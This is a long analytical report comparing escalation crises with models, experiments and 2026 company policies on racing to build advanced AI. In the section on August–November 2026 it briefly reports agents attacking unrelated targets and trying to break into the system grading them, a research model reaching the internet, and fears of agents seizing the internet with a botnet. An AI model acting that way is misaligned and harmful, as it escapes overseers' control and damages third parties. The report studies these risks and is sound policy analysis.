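The secret deal helped end the crisis, but Kennedy hid it even from his vice president, Lyndon Johnson. Because the deal was secret, most people believed for years that Khrushchev had simply backed down when the United States stood firm, although each side had given something up.

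### Skill or luck?

Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later thought the risk of nuclear war was no more than about one in a hundred. The peaceful outcome is weak evidence about who was closer. Someone who initially found risks of one in a hundred and one in three equally plausible should, after a peaceful ending, favor the lower figure by only about 60 percent to 40.

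In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied near misses in American nuclear forces to test two theories. According to the first, well-run organizations can handle dangerous technology safely through training, backup systems and learning from mistakes. According to the second, proposed by Charles Perrow, serious accidents will eventually happen, however careful people are, if a system is tightly coupled and its parts can interact in ways its operators don't foresee. Sagan had expected nuclear weapons to be a hard test for Perrow's theory, since none had ever gone off by accident, but he found far more close calls than that safety record suggested.

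Late on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was linked to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring instead set off the alarm ordering nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had started and were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights to stop them. The next day the Air Force carried out a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile, apparently without anyone considering how it might look to Moscow. The launch took place at a California base where other missiles had been fitted with nuclear warheads for the crisis.

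The Volk Field alarm supports Sagan's point that safety devices can cause accidents, because the danger came from a system meant to protect the bases. Somebody caught the mistake, as somebody caught all the others, and a defender of the more optimistic theory can cite that record. But at Volk Field, catching it depended on a man reaching the runway in time. Sagan also found that military organizations often played down such incidents, which made it harder to learn from them.

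Kennedy's restraint made an accident less likely to lead to war. If he had bombed the air defense site that Saturday, Khrushchev might have seen the lost U-2 near the Arctic very differently. But the nuclear alert that accompanied the blockade created more chances for accidents. Avoiding war seems to have taken both skill and luck.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan came close to war in May 2025. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls the fighting the worst direct conflict between them since 1999. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure.

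The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) describes how India and Pakistan tried to limit each step but often failed to make those limits understood. India avoided Pakistani military targets on the first night to show restraint, but sparing Pakistan's air defenses may have helped Pakistan shoot down several Indian aircraft. Pakistan could have treated the shootdowns as a sufficient answer, but on the next two nights it apparently sent waves of drones into India while publicly denying it. When India hit air defense radars in reply, it said it was responding in kind. To Pakistanis who believed their government's denial, the strikes looked like new aggression.

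The heaviest fighting came on the night of 9–10 May. India attacked at least eleven sites, including an air base near both the capital and the offices that handle Pakistan's nuclear planning. Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time. In the morning, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and three hours later the defense minister denied that one had been scheduled.

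By then the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was carrying messages between the two sides. Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart on their hotline at 9:15 a.m. Indian time, but the Indian general didn't answer. They spoke at 1:15 p.m. and agreed on a ceasefire at 3:30. The Stimson Center considers the American role major, though India says the two countries reached the agreement directly. Rubio could persuade and offer inducements, but he couldn't order either army to stop.

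The ceasefire also depended on what the governments wanted. After the last night's exchanges, neither could have been sure whose turn it was to retaliate, and each could have found a reason to continue. McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former officials from both countries for *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* and concluded that most of the escalation was deliberate, with some risk of accidents and misread signals. In her account, both sides saw little to gain from using nuclear weapons first and believed they could control the fighting, which made them bolder with conventional weapons.

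Both governments have since claimed success. India believes it showed that it can strike Pakistan without starting a nuclear war, and Pakistan believes it showed that it can hit back hard enough to deter India. McClafferty warns that these beliefs could encourage each to take greater risks next time. Grey made the same mistake, more innocently, when he put his confidence in his conference.

### Seven features in six cases

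The table compares six cases from this and earlier sections. The ratings are rough judgments of how far each feature was present. The bank in the bank run case is uninsured.

| Feature | 1914 | Naval race | Missile race | Bank run | Flash Crash | Cuba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for going first | Strong | Weak | Some | Strong | Strong | Some |
| Too little time to decide | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong | Some |
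| Plans fixed in advance | Strong | Some | Some | Weak | Strong | Some |
| Tight coupling | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong | Some |
| Poor knowledge of rivals' intentions | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Steps that cannot be undone | Strong | Weak | Weak | Some | Weak | Some |
| No outside authority | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| **How it ended** | General war | Germany cut back | Treaty limits | Failure unless rescued | Automatic halt | Private deal |

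Three of these cases escalated beyond anyone's control, at least for a while: 1914 on most readings, the bank run, and the Flash Crash before the exchange's safeguard stopped it. All three combined a strong reward for going first, too little time to decide, and tight coupling. Each of these features was weaker in the other three cases.

The first two features reinforce each other, because people who gain by acting early have a reason to act before they find out more. Tight coupling matters mostly because it leaves people less time, so the table can't show whether it also does harm in other ways.

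People in every case knew little about their rivals' intentions, so this can't explain why some cases escalated out of control and others didn't. It still led Britain and the United States to spend a great deal of money on ships and missiles, but they had years to discover their mistakes.

The lack of an outside authority doesn't separate the two groups either. The governments in the naval race, the missile race and the Cuban crisis had no authority above them, and they managed to stop. An authority seems to matter most when the process is too fast for the participants to stop, as in a bank run. Irreversible steps are a better guide to how bad the result will be than to whether a process runs away. Prices in the Flash Crash fell out of control but were mostly back to normal within the hour, while the German invasion of Belgium could not be undone.

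Better evidence comes from cases where one feature changed and the rest stayed much the same. The five-second trading pause in the Flash Crash added only time, and the bank rescue of March 2023 mainly weakened depositors' reason to withdraw first. The selling and the withdrawals both subsided. Six days of discussion moved Kennedy away from an air strike.

The fighting of May 2025 fits the pattern fairly well. It was fast, each side misread the other, and no one could order a halt, but neither side saw much reward in using nuclear weapons first. The crises of 1905–13 fit less well. Mobilizing first already offered a reward, though a smaller one while Russia was weak, yet none of these crises escalated out of control. This suggests that what governments want and what they are willing to give up determine whether they start such a process, and the features determine how hard it is to stop after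 that.

### How much six cases can prove

If each of the seven features is either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, and the table has only six cases. Many explanations will fit so few cases equally well. For example, a bank's promise to pay depositors in full, in the order they arrive, could count as a plan fixed in advance. With that one change, fixed plans would separate the runaway cases from the contained ones just as well as the reward for going first does.

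The rating of 1914 is the most disputed. If Copeland is right about Germany, 1914 does not belong in the runaway group, and the pattern depends on two financial cases, neither of which involved military forces. The features also tend to occur together. Railways and computers both shortened the time for decisions and tied the participants more closely to one another, so there are few historical examples of one change without the other.

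The cases also differ in scale. An arms race lasts for years and may contain several much faster crises. The missile race appears in the table as a slow process that treaties eventually limited, but it belongs in the contained group only because one of those crises, the thirteen days over Cuba, did not end in war.

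## Models and experiments on racing to build AI

No race to build advanced AI has finished, so researchers have used mathematical models and laboratory games to study how one might go. They mainly ask whether developers who all want to avoid a disaster could still cause one by hurrying.

### Trading safety for speed

Most of this work builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team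 whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams, so losing is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. It also adds a percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The team therefore makes the cut, and its rival has the same reason to do so. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, and at 0.5 the gain and the loss are equal. The teams stop there, with a 50 percent chance of disaster. Each still wins half the time, as it would have if both had taken every precaution.

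With *n* teams, the safety level is µ/(*en*), capped at 1. Halving the enmity in the example to 0.5 removes the risk. Having five teams instead of two, with the original enmity, raises the risk to 80 percent, because each team is less likely to win anyway and so loses less by taking risks. If µ is 2, which doubles the weight of capability, two teams take full precautions because they would gain too little by skimping on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts them toward speed.

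Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge could make the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams.

| | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the weaker team no longer gains by overtaking it. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.1, it takes only a tenth of the possible precautions. In every row of the table, teams are safest when they know neither capability. In the last row, though, teams that know both capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own.

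### When developers can watch each other

The teams in that model choose only once. Later work relaxes its assumptions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how investment in safety changes when developers have different capabilities and incomplete information about them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race, or they can pace themselves by slowing down so that safety research can keep up.

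Suppose racing together raises both firms' profits by 10 percent a year, and safety research moves at half their top speed. Pacing then lowers each firm's profit growth by 5 percentage points a year. If racing also brings a constant risk of disaster above 5 percent a year, both firms do better by pacing together.

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can last, as in a stag hunt, and at high levels only pacing can. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but the firms can still get stuck in a race even if safety research moves almost as fast as they do.

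Secrecy is dangerous in this model because a firm that can hide its newest capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds, which makes breaking the pace more tempting. The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues arises because the two models describe different effects of information. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a developer a reason to gamble, while being able to see what the rival does next makes cheating less worthwhile. Real developers can keep adjusting their speed, so the second effect probably matters more to them, unless a lead of a few weeks would settle the race.

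### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all economically important work. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show that whether states gain by racing to build it depends on what they fear most. Critics of a moratorium often say it would fail because each state would gain by continuing. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a state faster and so more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses avoids that risk.

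Four variables determine which choice is better. One is the gap in capability between the states. *W* is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything. *C* is how bad losing control would be, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. The last, σ, is uncertainty about the technology, and the higher it is, the more the result depends on luck.

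The table shows what one state can expect if the two are evenly matched, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When it is 4, each state does best to copy the other, and the game is a stag hunt. When it is 10, pausing is better even against a rival that races. More generally, if *L* is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, pausing beats racing against a paused rival if

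*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − exp(−0.15/σ))*L* − 1,

and against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(exp(0.15/σ) − 1)*L* − 1.

In the example, these limits are about 1.6 and 8.9. Doubling σ lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state gains less from speed when luck matters more. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

So whether evenly matched rivals face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends largely on how much worse a disaster is than losing. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster was no worse than the most hated rival's victory, which amounts to setting *C* at 0. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" expressed the same ranking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who reason this way might accept a double-digit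 risk of losing control of AI.

Even in a stag hunt, the states have to trust each other. If *C* is 4, a state should pause unless it thinks its rival is more than 69 percent likely to race. If *C* is 2, the threshold is only 21 percent, so a modest suspicion would be enough to restart the race.

Suppose instead that the rivals are unequal, and the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If *C* is above about 1.4, the leader will pause whatever the laggard does. But if *C* is below 3.6, the laggard will race even if the leader pauses. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

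The model makes pausing look somewhat better than it would be. If both states pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence, so the "moratorium" is a slow and perfectly careful race. A ban that might last decades would not offer either state that benefit. Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These are evidence of growing concern, but they don't show that any government thinks losing control would be several times worse than losing to a rival.

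### People playing the race

The players in these models calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests what people do, using participants recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it.

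A winner who had played Unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance, depending on the group, of losing everything he had earned in the race. Playing Unsafe in fewer rounds reduced this chance proportionally. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people's attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict their choices. Both predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels. They chose it 64 percent of the time when the maximum was 10 percent, but the researchers added that group after seeing the earlier results.

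The rules may explain why the higher maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race, one Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it carries only a ninth of the maximum risk. A player can therefore win the whole prize instead of half by accepting a 10 percent risk in the most dangerous version, or about 7 percent in the middle one.

The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted, and found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if their rival had just chosen it. The link was weaker, and narrowly missed statistical significance, when the analysis accounted for each pair's general level of risk-taking, so some of it may come from pairs who took more risks throughout.

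The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant, and only in some versions of the analysis. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead tended to take more risks.

An experiment like this can show that people sometimes match a rival's haste when their own money is at stake, but not how much of the haste was due to competition, because every participant had a rival. Unlike the participants, companies decide over years, through boards and staff, and they have to deal with regulators and can talk to each other. A setback in the game also hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, so the players were more like a company risking a ruinous product failure than one risking a disaster for everybody.

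### Language models playing the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a larger team that included Fernández Domingos and Han had seven language models play the companies in the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, but individuals varied much more than repeated runs of any one model.

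The prompt could affect a model's choices more than the game did. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The larger models may have done better, but the main test did not include them.

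In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time. The theory of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that this rate should rise steadily as players are added, and it did not. But the experiment is a poor test of their theory because adding players also changed the payoffs.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences between models in a wider range of games. It tested 15 models on 1,535 written scenarios, including arms races, and in 39 percent of cases the models failed to choose the action that was best for both sides combined. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose that action 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast only 2 percent. Adding a mediator to the scenarios helped more than the other remedies tested. Because the models differ so much, we can learn little from one model's results about how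 AI systems in general would behave in a race, let alone how companies would.

### A lead that looks permanent

A race between states could lead to war before anyone won it. Rendall and colleagues consider the possibility that AI will speed up its own development so much that the first state to reach superintelligence gains a decisive advantage. A rival that expected this would have the motive for preventive war that Fearon described.

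In the earlier example of a declining state, attacking was worth 2 and waiting 1.9. If the rival's AI left the state no chance of winning a later war, waiting would be worth only 1, so the case for attacking would be much stronger. But waiting would still be better if the war did damage worth more than 4, instead of the 3 in the example. A war between nuclear powers would presumably do far more damage than that.

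This is one reason Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a rival's AI program. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not be enough to stop the program. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

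A lead might well be temporary. Fearon himself argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and others think that spies would soon erase any advantage. But governments could act on a mistaken belief that a lead would last, just as the generals of 1914 acted on mistaken beliefs. They could also disagree about who was ahead, because AI capabilities are harder to measure than missiles are to count.

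The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build up a lead in AI so that it could then slow down and make its AI safe. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports him, since the leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger and both sides know it. But the model leaves out the possibility that the laggard attacks. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not start a preventive war and that the United States would choose to use its lead for safety.

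### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed using the laggard's motive to prevent the race. As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, the United States and China might sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centers. The proposal's name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, recalls the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

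The threat of sabotage would not have to be very reliable. In the first row of the moratorium table, a state gets 0.57 by racing alone and 0.50 if both pause. If there were a 13 percent chance that sabotage would stop the state and leave it with nothing, racing alone would be worth less than a joint pause, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt without any outside authority. The calculation leaves out retaliation for the sabotage, which could be much worse for both sides than losing the race.

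Another objection is that threatening sabotage would create new reasons to strike first. Retaliation with well-protected nuclear weapons can wait, but sabotage has to come before the rival's AI is finished or well defended, so a government that waits for certainty may lose its chance. Its rival, expecting an attack, has reason to hide its data centers, work faster or disable the other side's means of sabotage. Each of these steps would make the first government more inclined to act early.

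Schelling's problem of nervous governments acting on weak evidence would also recur, and could be worse, because work inside a building is harder to observe than an approaching bomber.

Analysts disagree about whether sabotage could stop a determined program. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argued in 2025 that it probably wouldn't work. If they are right, an attack could provoke a nuclear-armed rival without ending the race. If governments knew more about each other's progress, they would be less likely to make mistakes. They could also use that information to check an agreement to slow down, and would then have less need to threaten sabotage.

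## What AI developers and governments have done under competition

The models of AI races do not show whether a real company can slow down while its competitors carry on. In 2026 two frontier developers did so for short periods. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, twice paused some of its training, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed training its next model. By then both had safety policies that let them consider their rivals' conduct.

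### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

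In 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. These conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

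Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." The head of Google DeepMind had also recently questioned whether any one company could slow down without help from regulators.

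Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, describes the difficulty of taking precautions under competition as a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and the others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. The policy therefore separates the precautions Anthropic expects to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry but can't promise to follow alone. An appendix covers three situations in which Anthropic's promises depend on competitors.

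| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that none of them will soon match its own highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all those with such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay if it has to |
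| One of them has a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first promise resembles the behavior of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who can be more cautious when the lead is large. The second resembles that of a stag hunter who will stay at his post if he is sure the others will. None of the three requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with a careless competitor, which is when the models predict the most danger. The second promise also takes effect only once there is strong evidence about everyone else, so two companies that both adopted it could each wait for the other to go first. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

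### August to November 2026

OpenAI was the first to slow down, and its 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gave two reasons. The first was that an upcoming model, Astra, showed early signs of reaching the most serious level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. The second was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system grading them. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026), described a narrower measure, a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

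*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking with his staff about a voluntary pause that rival companies would join.

Anthropic's chief executive made a similar case in public that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thought every developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and he feared that in six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he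 thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

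Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei warned that some useful forms of the second step would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

OpenAI then paused again, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the new precautions. The company now trains frontier models without a live internet connection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring software automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet, and that the model's output stops within 35 seconds of an order to halt research work. These measures resemble the circuit breakers on stock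 exchanges, but they halt only OpenAI's work, not its competitors'.

The US government became involved on 29 September, when companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. In December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, but none of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

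The White House also moved in September to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help a government explain an accident before the other side misreads it, as the Moscow–Washington line was supposed to do, but it doesn't slow AI development in either country. China has criticized the proposed slowdown as a Cold War tactic. It has some grounds for suspicion, because under Amodei's plan the two countries would cooperate on safety while the United States kept its controls on exports to China. The country that is behind gives up more in a slowdown that preserves the existing order, and Japan came to resent the Washington Naval Treaty for roughly this reason.

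On 30 November both companies went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that they argued for shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind. They did not propose a level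 for the first limit or name anyone to enforce it.

### Six weeks or three days

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called it "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

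The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the same delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

Both can be right, because Amodei was measuring Anthropic's position in the race and Lifland was measuring when dangerous AI will arrive. If Anthropic leads a competitor by three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead. But Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay, so the postponed model can use better methods when training starts. The company's main permanent loss is the help the new model would have given its researchers in those six weeks. If the model would have made research 5 percent faster (an invented figure), the loss is 5 percent of 42 days, or about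 two days.

This is also why Lifland expects more from a much shorter delay. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The wait recurs with every such model and delays the work that speeds up the next one. Amodei suggested that a law might start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
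|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide ranges. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. His group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, but its estimate for the six-week delay is low because research continued, not because of the group's politics.

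Neither figure measures what Anthropic meant to achieve with the time. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a model even if the next model arrives only three days later than it otherwise would have.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, one person asked whether the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and be moving on to the next stage as usual. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably lead someone to blow the whistle.

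### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer that uses its models to build better models has a positive feedback loop, known as recursive self-improvement. Suppose the first improvement takes twelve months and each improvement makes research 20 percent faster. The second then takes ten months, the third a little over eight, and the first ten take about five years instead of ten years. But research also gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. If each improvement is 20 percent harder to find than the last, the two effects cancel and every improvement takes twelve months. If each is 30 percent harder, progress slows despite the help from AI.

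METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the loop at Anthropic. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on test scores, staffing and computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

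METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because its data had understated Anthropic's earlier progress.

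METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. He also reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. The feedback loop is probably operating, but one year of data can't show whether it will keep strengthening or run into harder problems.

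Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company counts it as crossed if it observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress, automated research could plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In July it clarified that a steady or slowing rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

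Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, and outside review of its risk reports, but doesn't require the company to stop.

The company running the loop could interrupt it, as the 14-day wait is meant to do, so the loop alone isn't a runaway process. It becomes harder to stop when several companies have such loops and each fears falling behind. The loop also makes a lead more valuable, because at double the old pace, a company three months behind is missing what used to be six months of progress.

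### Do the companies have a choice?

Developers often describe themselves as trapped by competition. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80 percent chance that things will go well if it builds the most advanced AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a less careful rival does. Stopping alone would then seem to make a good outcome less likely.

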